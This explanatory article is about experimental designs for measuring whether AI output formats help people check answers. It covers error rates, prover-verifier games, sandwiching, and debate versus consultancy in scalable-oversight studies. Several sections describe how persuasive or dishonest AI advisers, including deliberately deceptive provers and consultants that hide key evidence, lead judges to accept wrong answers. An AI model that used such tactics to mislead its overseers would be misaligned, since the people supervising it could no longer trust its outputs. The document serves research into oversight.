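# How to measure whether an AI output format is easy to check: experimental designs and their pitfalls

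## What a checkability experiment measures

A checkability experiment tests whether an AI system's output format helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. An AI can present the same answer in different output formats, such as on its own, with reasoning steps, with quotations from a source, as a graph, or with arguments for and against it. The experimenter shows people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers in different formats, asks them to accept or reject each answer, and counts the mistakes. The person who accepts or rejects the answers is called the judge. A format's checkability is how well it lets a given judge accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

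A bathroom floor will do as an example. It is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, each tile measures 6 inches, and the question is how many square feet the floor covers. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, use this problem to illustrate their formats; it comes from GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems. The right answer is 50. An AI might reply in any of these ways:

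| Output format | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 50 square feet. |
| Reasoning steps | The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, which is 5 feet. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, which is 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60 square feet. |
| Short program | width = 10 × 6 / 12 = 5; length = 20 × 6 / 12 = 10; area = 5 × 10 = 50 |

The reasoning steps wrongly convert 120 inches to 12 feet instead of 10. Judges who see only the answer have to solve the problem themselves, which is more work than checking the five small sums in the steps. But judges who see the steps may still miss the error, because the wrong line reads as smoothly as the others and people expect to see 12 in a sentence about inches and feet.

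This table can't show whether reasoning steps make errors harder to find, because only one of the formats contains an error. A fair comparison puts the same mistake into every format, although a bare answer can show only the mistake's result, 60. Zhou and colleagues encoded each solution once, with a tag on the faulty step, and rendered that encoding as plain text, highlighted text, program-like code and a graph.

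### The parts of the experiment

The experimenter needs questions with known answers, a mix of right and wrong AI answers to those questions, and at least two formats to show them in. The judges work under some limit of knowledge, information or time that stops them from simply settling the question themselves. Each judge accepts or rejects the AI's answer, and the experimenter scores these verdicts against the known answers.

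*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind. Participants judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. Each participant saw four right and four wrong answers, all in one of five formats: the answer alone, the model's raw reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer that a second model wrote afterwards, or arguments on both sides. The participants were high school graduates, about 25 per format. They knew enough to follow an explanation but, the experimenters hoped, not enough to solve the problems. If they could solve the problems, they could ignore the explanations, and comparing the groups would not show how the formats affect checking.

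The answer-only baseline is the condition in which judges see the answer alone, and an experiment without one is hard to interpret. If judges get 81% of their verdicts right when they see the AI's reasoning, the reasoning may have helped, or the questions may have been easy and the reasoning made no difference. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition math problems, half of them with the model's justification and half without. The students were right 80.9% of the time with the justification and 83.6% of the time without it. The drop is about four verdicts in 150, which is not evidence that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

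Zhu and colleagues also gave the items to three weaker judges, small language models that had to answer without reasoning first. Their average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 84.8% when they could see the same justifications. Checkability therefore depends on the judge as well as the format, and a result for one kind of judge may not hold for another.

### Two kinds of mistake

A verdict can come out in four ways:

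| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | True acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection | True rejection |

Each rate is calculated within a single column. The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that judges accept, and the false rejection rate is the share they reject, so these two add up to one. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that judges accept.

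Some studies instead report a share along the top row. Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In their answer-only baseline, false trust was 47.3%, while the false acceptance rate was 54.2%. Both measures are legitimate, but false trust falls when the experimenter puts fewer wrong answers into the set, even if the judges behave as before.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, throws the two kinds of mistake together. Suppose judges see 20 right answers and 20 wrong ones in each of two formats:

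| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| True acceptance rate | 90% | 65% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 35% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 25% |
| Accuracy | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The two formats suit different uses. B is much better for drug doses, where a wrong answer can kill and a needless second look takes a few minutes. A wastes less time on a list of leads that someone will go over again anyway. A may also have merely made people more willing to say yes. Separating this tendency (the criterion) from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity) requires a further calculation.

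Equal accuracy with unequal error rates turns up in real data too. These are the figures from Palod and colleagues for three of their formats:

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that reasoning traces persuade without informing. Their figures don't fully support this. Compared with the baseline, the trace raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong answers, so it also helped people tell them apart. The two formats differed by seven points in how often people accepted wrong answers, but with only about 100 verdicts per format, chance could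 easily have produced that gap.

Accuracy can also be high when a judge checks nothing. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer unread scores 90%. A judge can also score well by rejecting everything. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, each participant saw nine wrong solutions and one right one. The graph was the best format, with 85.6% correct verdicts against 73.5% for plain text, but a participant who rejected all ten solutions would have scored 90%. As a partial safeguard, participants who rejected a solution also had to name the faulty step, and on that task the graph scored 85.2% and plain text 66.1%. This is decent evidence that the graph helped people find errors, but with only one right solution per person, the study provides very little evidence about false rejection.

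### Completeness and soundness

The two rates that matter correspond to completeness and soundness, two properties of interactive proofs in computer science. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The proof system is complete if the verifier accepts true claims, and sound if no prover can make the verifier accept a false one.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, carried these ideas over to language models. Write x for a problem, π(x) for the solution that the prover gives, and v for the verifier's score, where 1 means full acceptance and 0 means rejection. Their definition of checkability then has two conditions:

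- **Completeness:** for every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same model family, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Soundness is the harder of the two requirements. It covers every wrong answer that a comparable model could produce, including a model trained specifically to deceive this verifier, and not just the helpful model's own mistakes. Restricting it to one model family keeps the requirement reasonable, because a judge only has to withstand deception by the kind of system whose answers they are reading.

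Neither people nor models can meet these conditions perfectly in ordinary language, so Kirchner and colleagues study a relaxed version. The helpful prover should usually be right, and the verifier should accept most of its right solutions but few wrong solutions from adversaries with limited training in fooling it. In the outcome table, this means a high true acceptance rate and a low false acceptance rate on wrong answers written to convince. Testing the verifier only on a model's honest errors is easier than testing soundness. A single successful deception disproves soundness in the strict sense, but even if every adversarial answer fails, a better deceiver might still succeed.

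Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, object to the completeness condition because it requires the model to be right on every problem, which depends on the model's ability. A model can fail on some problems and still give easily checked solutions to others. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the model's solution whenever it is right and reject every wrong one. Their definition is better for experiments on formats, and it matches the outcome table, since the true acceptance rate counts only right answers. They also train one model to solve problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in checkable form while keeping the answer, so only the output format changes. The rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time, against 57.0% for the originals. However, the verifier was another language model, and Kim and Lee ran no test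 with people.

A human judge who makes mistakes faces a tradeoff between accepting good outputs (completeness) and rejecting faulty ones (soundness). Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, discuss an organizer who reviews a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements and rejects it at the first apparent clash. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are ten requirements, that a faulty schedule breaks one of them, and that the organizer never overlooks a real clash but sees a false one in 2% of checks on sound entries. With five random checks, the organizer accepts 90% of good schedules and 53% of faulty ones. With twenty, the organizer accepts 67% of good schedules and 8% of faulty ones.

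### Why the judges are weak

Much of the interest in checkability comes from the problem of scalable oversight, which is how to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at the task. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that in November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof consists of millions of lines in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. Two leading Lean organizations confirmed that it is correct, but human readers can understand almost none of it. Legal opinions and diagnoses have no equivalent of a proof checker, so a person still has to read them and decide whether they are right.

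An experimenter cannot study that situation directly, because scoring the verdicts requires known answers, which nobody has in that situation. Instead, the experimenter chooses questions with known answers and judges who lack the knowledge, information or time to settle them alone. These weak judges are in roughly the same position as experts judging the answers of a far more capable system.

It is a reasonable guess that a format which helps a high school graduate check exam physics they cannot do will also help an expert check superhuman work. But the graduate lacks knowledge that thousands of people have and that textbooks explain, while the expert may lack knowledge that no human has. There is also little real-world use to test the guess against. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight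 protocols in production.

Some researchers use small language models as the weak judges. Kirchner and colleagues do so because models scale better than human judges and let the experimenter vary the capability gap between prover and verifier. But the substitution is risky. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared the two kinds of judge on ten scientific and technological discoveries, using debates in which two AI systems argued for opposing answers. Only the people corrected their judgments, so an experiment with model judges alone would have missed the benefit to people.

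### Persuasive, popular and faithful formats

A persuasive format raises acceptance whether or not the answer is right. At the extreme, the true and false acceptance rates would both be 100%, and the verdicts would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised both rates compared with the baseline, from 60.4% to 74.0% for right answers and from 54.2% to 58.0% for wrong ones. An experiment that tested only right answers would have found a gain of nearly 14 points and missed the increase in false acceptance.

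People also liked that same one-sided argument best. Judges called it helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, against 56.5% for the reasoning trace, although the AI had used the trace to reach its answer and the argument came later. When judges found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and were right 55.8% of the time, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they found it unhelpful. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that users' trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its verdict, even when the reasoning was flawed. The format people like least can also be the one they check worst, as plain text was for the students in Zhou and colleagues' study. But a questionnaire alone could not have shown how well the students checked it.

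An explanation is faithful if it reports the reasoning the model actually used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) stresses that a fluent and persuasive explanation can be unfaithful. Faithfulness matters less for checkability than one might expect. Suppose the AI remembered the answer to the bathroom problem from its training data and made up the steps afterwards. Correct steps would still prove that the floor covers 50 square feet, so a judge who had checked them would have a good reason to accept the answer. Zhang and colleagues call this verifiability without transparency. Conversely, a complete record of the model's internal arithmetic would be faithful, but no human judge could use it. Faithfulness becomes important when the question is about the model itself, such as whether an irrelevant hint in the prompt swayed it. Accept-or-reject verdicts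 on the model's answers cannot settle such questions.

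## Giving the AI an advantage over the judge

Judges who can work out the answer themselves don't need the AI's support, so an experimenter can't learn anything about the format from their verdicts. Most judges can settle some questions alone and not others. Write k for the share they can settle alone, and h for the share of correct verdicts on the rest, where the format matters. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × h

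Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges are right on 80% of the questions they can't settle alone when they see format A, and on 60% when they see format B. If they can't settle any of the questions alone, their overall scores are 80% and 60%. If they can settle 90% of the questions alone, their scores are 98% and 96%, and the experimenter needs about 15 times as many verdicts to detect the difference.

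Experimenters therefore create an information gap by letting the AI see or do things the judge can't. If the gap is too wide, judges can't follow the AI's support in any format, so they guess in all of them and the formats again look alike.

### Ways to create the gap

The simplest way to give the AI an advantage is to let it read a document that the judge can't see. If the document is a little-known piece of fiction, the judge can't rely on memory and has to start from a guess. Giving the judge only a short time to read the document has a similar effect. The drawback is that the AI's only advantage is having read the document. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argue that future systems will probably also surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, and that experiments should cover those gaps too.

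An experimenter can also withhold tools from the judge. The AI might run a program that the judge can only read, or search the web when the judge can't. This is hard to enforce when judges work at home, because they can open another browser tab.

Asking questions beyond the judge's knowledge gives the AI an advantage in skill, as when high school graduates judged answers to physics exam questions. But judges' knowledge varies, so a few will know the answers.

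Finally, the experimenter can use an adviser model that is more capable than the judge. Kenton and colleagues used Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser and four language models as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. But better benchmark scores do not guarantee that a model has more knowledge about the particular answers in the experiment.

### Sandwiching

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design that supplies both the gap and a way to score the results. It is called sandwiching because the AI is more capable than the non-experts in the study but less capable than the experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without expert help, and the experts mark the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature.

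Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. They used existing answer keys instead of experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One group answered questions from MMLU, which draws on exams from high school to professional level. Another answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words. They had five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. People using the chat assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than people working unaided.

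One of the five people in each group hardly needed the assistant. On MMLU, that person scored 84% unaided, against 57% for the other four. On QuALITY, the scores were 89% and 49%. Both people beat the model's best result, so Bowman and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. The concern was justified, because the model had no knowledge advantage over them. But dropping a fifth of the participants after seeing their scores is drastic. It would be better to give everyone a qualifying test on separate questions and set the cut-off in advance.

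As models have improved, it has become harder to find tasks that they can't already solve and that have reliable answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) surveyed the available benchmarks for tasks with checkable answers and found that most either were saturated, meaning that models already solve nearly everything in them, or had unreliable answer keys.

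### Hiding the story from the judge

Much of the evidence on debate comes from a design that uses QuALITY's stories and never shows them to the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, ran it as follows:

1. The experimenters take a question about an old science fiction story. They keep only hard questions, which most people got wrong with 45 seconds to look at the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.
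2. They cut the four answer options to two: the right one and the wrong one that careful readers found most tempting.
3. Two debaters, who can read the whole story, each defend one of the answers. In each round a debater may write 750 characters, of which up to 250 may be quotation.
4. The judge sees the question, the two answers, the arguments and the quotations. Yellow highlighting marks the quotations that match the story word for word.
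5. After each round the judge states a probability for each answer, then either stops or pays a small penalty in points for another round.

Without the checked quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way of finding out.

In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single consultant who has read the story argues for one of the two answers, and the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the answer at random, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of today's practice, in which people rate the output of a single AI and may reward whatever sounds true.

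Consultancy fits the accept-or-reject scheme directly. When a human consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time, which is a false acceptance rate. In a debate, a judge who picks the wrong answer makes a false acceptance and a false rejection at once, so debate experiments usually report only accuracy.

### Results from 2022 to 2024

In the earliest of these experiments, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question. Each worker rotated through three conditions: the story alone, the story with short quotations that human writers had picked to support each answer, and the story with those quotations plus an argument for each answer. Workers did worst with the story alone and best with the quotations but no arguments.

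Perhaps the arguments failed because neither side answered the other. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes, and kept only the better half of the 32 judges they tried out. Under the milder of two incentives to abstain when unsure, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw the story and quotations, and 72.2% of the time when they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments. Chance could easily explain the difference.

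Michael and colleagues then hid the story completely from the judges and hired experienced student debaters. Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies. Debate had no such advantage with GPT-4 as the adviser, where judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. A change in participants confounded the comparison, because debates began in February 2023 and the experimenters only devised the consultancy condition in June, after the group had changed.

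In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Kenton and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine tasks, with language models as judges. Debate beat consultancy on all nine, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only on the tasks with a hidden article. Even on those tasks, the judge did better with the article than with the debate. On mathematics, logic and science questions, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over the judge's unaided answers.

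### What the quotations contribute

The results from the tasks with nothing hidden raise the possibility that debate helps in the hidden-story design because it gives the judge pieces of the story, and that the arguments around those pieces contribute little.

In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right more often than in the consultancies, and the choice of text they saw could well be the reason. The amount of text can't explain it, because judges saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average, or some 970 characters) than in consultancies (5.8%). A debater with the right answer benefits from quoting the lines that prove it, while a consultant with the wrong answer benefits from leaving them out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Debate brought no gain with GPT-4,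 which quoted only about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters.

Khan and colleagues tested arguments and quotations separately and together, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotations alone. Similarly, the workers in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues gained from quotations but had no clear further gain from arguments. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of debate's advantage in the earlier studies comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

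A format that retrieves the decisive lines for the judge is useful when the source is long, such as a 3,000-page court file. But if retrieval explains the hidden-story result, that result is weak evidence about formats for checking a proof or a computer program, where the judge already has every line and needs help finding the wrong one. To separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of the arguments, an experimenter can add a condition that shows the judge both debaters' quotations without their arguments. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues ran that condition with human judges, so it is unclear how much of their ten-point gain over consultancy came from the arguments rather than the quotations.

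### Debates without a hidden story

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka et al., 2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true, before and after a three-round discussion with one GPT-4o adviser (consultancy) or two (debate). The advisers still had some advantage because they had reference sources to cite, but the judges also had their own knowledge and opinions. Over 448 sessions in each condition, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it nearly unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after).

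That flat line hides a lot of movement. Rahman and colleagues break the consultancy sessions down by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge agreed at the start, and from those counts one can work out how often judges sided with the consultant:

| | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant defended the right verdict (218 sessions) | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant defended the wrong verdict (230 sessions) | 39% | 63% |

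Consultancy raised acceptance of correct answers by 22 points and of incorrect answers by 23 or 24. It made people more likely to agree with the consultant, by about the same amount whether the consultant was right or wrong.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a more recent experiment, in which no text was hidden. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror-image molecules. They then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy as a consultant, and chose again. The human part of the study included 507 judgments across five conditions, some with group discussion. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for individual debate judges and fell from 51.25% to 48.75% for consultancy judges.

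The debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, which makes the size of debate's benefit hard to estimate. Debate's advantage is 19 points in the change in scores but only 9 points in the final scores, and with groups of 92 and 80 people, chance could easily produce a 9-point difference. The debate group started lower partly because 49% of its judges had a mistaken general belief about the technology, compared with 40% of the consultancy judges.

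A low start also leaves more room to rise. If everyone had ignored the material and tossed a coin the second time, the debate group would have gained almost 9 points and the consultancy group would have lost about 1. The reversals show that this is not what happened:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 | 41 of 80 |
| Right after | 53 of 92 | 39 of 80 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
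| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Of the 38 debate judges who started with the right answer, only 4 switched to the wrong one, whereas about 19 would have if they had decided by coin toss. The table also shows that, despite the paper's title, debate corrected no larger a share of mistaken judges than consultancy did. Its advantage was that it misled far fewer of the judges who had started out right.

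If both groups had started at 50% and still changed their minds at these rates, debate would have ended at about 62% and consultancy at about 49%, a difference of 14 points. This correction is rough and doesn't account for other differences between the groups, such as average pay, which was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy. An experimenter can avoid most of the problem by randomly assigning people to formats within each level of starting belief, and by comparing final verdicts among people who gave the same first verdict.

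Asking for a first verdict can bias the final one, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. A separate answer-only group avoids this problem but needs more participants.

### What the choice of baseline does

The human results so far look like this when set side by side:

| Study | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
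| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% and 63.2% | 60.0% | 70.1% | not tested |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 51.25% and 41.3% | 48.75% | 57.6% | not tested |

Where there are two unaided figures, they come from the first verdicts of the consultancy group and the debate group. For Michael and colleagues, the unaided figure comes from the probabilities judges gave before the debate, and the full-text figure is an estimate based on the debaters' ratings of the answer key.

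In the row for Khan and colleagues, debate is 28 points better than no help, 10 points better than consultancy, and about as good as reading the story. A paper that reported only one of these comparisons would give a very different impression of the format. Consultancy, which does worse in most of these comparisons, still beat the unaided judges by 18 points, because even a dishonest consultant has to quote something.

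Consultancy is a useful condition, but a poor one to rely on alone. Kenton and colleagues call it a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, which is more often than most AI systems in use are wrong. They therefore also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use but no safer, because the judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it chose the right or the wrong answer.

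The studies by Parrish and colleagues look like failures of debate partly because their baseline already included the story and the selected quotations, so the arguments had to help judges more than that evidence alone did. If they had compared the full debate only with the story, the first study would have counted as a success.

A score for full access shows how much of the gap a format closes. Khan and colleagues use a measure called performance gap recovered:

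gap recovered = (accuracy with the format − unaided accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with full access − unaided accuracy)

With human judges, debate recovers (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or 97%, of the gap. But the 89% comes from an earlier group of readers on a somewhat harder set of questions. If the same judges would have scored 100% with the story in front of them, the figure falls to 70%. The measure depends on the accuracy of both reference scores, and when they are close together, small errors in either one can change the result a lot.

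### Testing whether the gap is real

Before the main experiment, an experimenter can run a pilot on the same questions to check that access to the text or tools gives a real advantage. Some people from the same pool as the judges answer without help, and others answer with full access. The unaided group should score close to chance, and the group with full access should be right nearly every time. If people with full access also do badly, the questions are ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, and changing the output format won't fix either problem.

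The unaided score gives a rough estimate of k, the share of questions that judges can settle alone. If people guess whenever they don't know, k = 2 × accuracy − 1 with two options, and k = (4 × accuracy − 1) ÷ 3 with four. The judges in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 60% on two-option questions, so they could settle about 20% of them alone. On four-option QuALITY questions, the participant whom Bowman and colleagues excluded could settle about 85%, and the other four about 32%. The estimate fails when people hold false beliefs instead of guessing, as in the 2026 experiment, where the starting score was 41.3%. A low score then means that the judges need to unlearn false beliefs as well as get help.

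The pilot should also test whether the AI has knowledge the judges lack, because otherwise they can't gain from its advice. Elasky and colleagues tested debate in five pairs of language models, with the stronger model as debater and the weaker as judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles, with nothing hidden from the judge. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. The stronger model solved more problems than the judge in all five pairs, but debate improved the judge's verdicts in only three, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers.

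The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge did not predict which pairs would benefit from debate. In one programming pair, the debater solved 65% of the problems and the judge 52%, and debate did not help. In another, the gap was smaller, 74% to 65%, and debate did help. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them.

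Five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues tested no people. But the check takes little work and is easy to adapt to human judges. The experimenter can give the AI and a pilot group of judges the same set of right and wrong answers, without any support, and ask both to accept or reject each one. If the AI does no better than the people, it has no advantage on this task, however capable it is in general, and the experimenter should choose harder questions or weaker judges before comparing formats.

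## Expert and novice judges

Studies of AI advice variously define experts by job title, score on a screening test, or claimed knowledge of the subject. None of these directly measures a judge's ability to answer the experiment's questions alone, and that ability limits how much a format can help.

### What makes a judge an expert

Credentials are the easiest evidence of expertise to collect. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave diagnostic advice on chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. The radiologists counted as the experts because the other doctors have less training in reading chest X-rays, though they often do it. The radiologists did better on average, but the groups overlapped. About 4% of the other doctors got all eight cases right, while 3% of the radiologists got no more than half right.

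A screening test measures skill directly, but it may be easier or harder than the experiment. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, first asked 136 people to identify six birds from photographs. A clustering algorithm split them into 83 experts, who averaged 84% on the test, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. In the experiment, participants named each of twelve birds before seeing the AI's answer. The paper's reported gains from AI assistance imply that the experts got only 47% of these first answers right, and the non-experts 7%. The test scores were higher partly because the test gave credit for naming the bird's family as well as its species.

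Self-rated familiarity requires one extra question per item and can vary from item to item, but people misjudge what they know. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the answer immediately still misjudged one in five bare answers.

Experimenters can also vary the subject matter instead of the people. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) used handwritten digits, either the familiar ones or those of Kannada, a South Indian script. The script affected how long their 96 participants took and how correct and helpful they found the system's explanations. This design lets experimenters randomly assign people to high or low expertise, which is impossible with radiologists.

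The most useful measure of a judge's expertise is unaided accuracy on the experiment's own items, meaning how often the judge gives the right verdict when shown only the answer. It is in the same units as the result, so it shows how much a format could improve the judge's accuracy. It also lets readers compare a judge who is right 90% of the time unaided with one in another study who is right 47% of the time, even if their fields are as different as radiology and birdwatching.

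To measure a judge's unaided skill, an experimenter can start each session with a block of answers without supporting material, drawn at random from the item pool. This block should come first because judging with support can change a person's skill. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a study of architectural styles in which incorrect explanations left people worse at the task when they later worked alone.

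The answers used to sort judges into experts and novices shouldn't also serve as the baseline for the format effect. A judge who is right 70% of the time will get four or fewer of eight items right about one time in five. Some judges will therefore be classed as novices by bad luck, and they will do better on the next items in any format. If the baseline comes from separate items, researchers won't mistake this improvement for a benefit of the format.

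Zhu and colleagues apply the same idea to individual items instead of people. They separate the items on which the answer-only verdict was wrong from those on which it was right. A good justification should correct the wrong verdicts but only needs to leave the right ones unchanged.

### Certifying questions with GPQA

An experimenter can also use questions already found to be too hard for novices. The best-known set is GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each. According to labindex, a website that catalogues AI benchmarks, Rein, Hou and colleagues created it for experiments on scalable oversight. They tested each question on experts with PhD-level knowledge of the field and on skilled people from outside it. The experts scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognized afterwards. The non-experts scored 34%, even with unrestricted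 use of the web.

Guessing would give 25%, so by the formula in the previous section, the non-experts could settle about 12% of the questions on their own, and the experts between 53% and 65%. The experts' much higher score is evidence that most of the questions are difficult, not just ambiguous.

Many researchers use only the 198 questions of the Diamond subset. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) describes these as questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* quotes the 65% and 34% figures for this subset, but labindex gives a separate expert score for Diamond, so the two figures appear to describe the full set. New novices will probably do a little better on Diamond than the original ones, because the questions were chosen partly for the original novices' wrong answers, and some of those were bad luck. Experimenters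 should therefore measure their own judges' unaided accuracy.

AI models now answer nearly all of the benchmark's questions correctly. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. Labindex cites an Epoch AI estimate that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid, which would make these scores about as high as they can go.

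The questions are still hard for people, so a study of human judges can use them. But a novice with web access can now get most of the answers from a chatbot, so the 34% figure no longer describes how well such a novice can do. The top model also gets only nine Diamond questions wrong, and some of those may be errors in the answer key. That is too few natural errors for an experiment, so researchers have to take wrong answers from weaker models or plant them.

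### Doctors and programmers given wrong answers

In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, each doctor saw six cases with right advice and two with wrong advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but some doctors were told it came from an AI. The doctors could accept the suggested diagnosis, accept it with a slight modification, or reject it and give their own.

Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and 28% rejected both. Among the other doctors, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. Everyone else accepted one of the two, so these shares give the false acceptance rates, and the reported differences in accuracy then give the true acceptance rates:

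| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 62% |

The radiologists did better with both right and wrong advice. Greater skepticism alone would have made them reject more of the right advice too. They still accepted half of the wrong diagnoses in their own specialty, so a study with expert judges can leave plenty of room for a better format to improve accuracy. They rated advice lower when it carried an AI label but were no less accurate with it, so their opinions were a poor guide to their behavior. Since all the doctors saw the advice in the same form, the study can't show whether another form would have helped either group.

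Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, did not find that people who knew a topic were better at spotting wrong answers about it. Twelve programmers compared ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with answers from Stack Overflow and rated their familiarity with each topic. They had 20 minutes in total and could run code and search the web, but could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or put it to ChatGPT. They missed 39% of the wrong answers, and a chi-square test found no significant link between topic expertise and these misses. Yet six of the twelve blamed their own lack of expertise.

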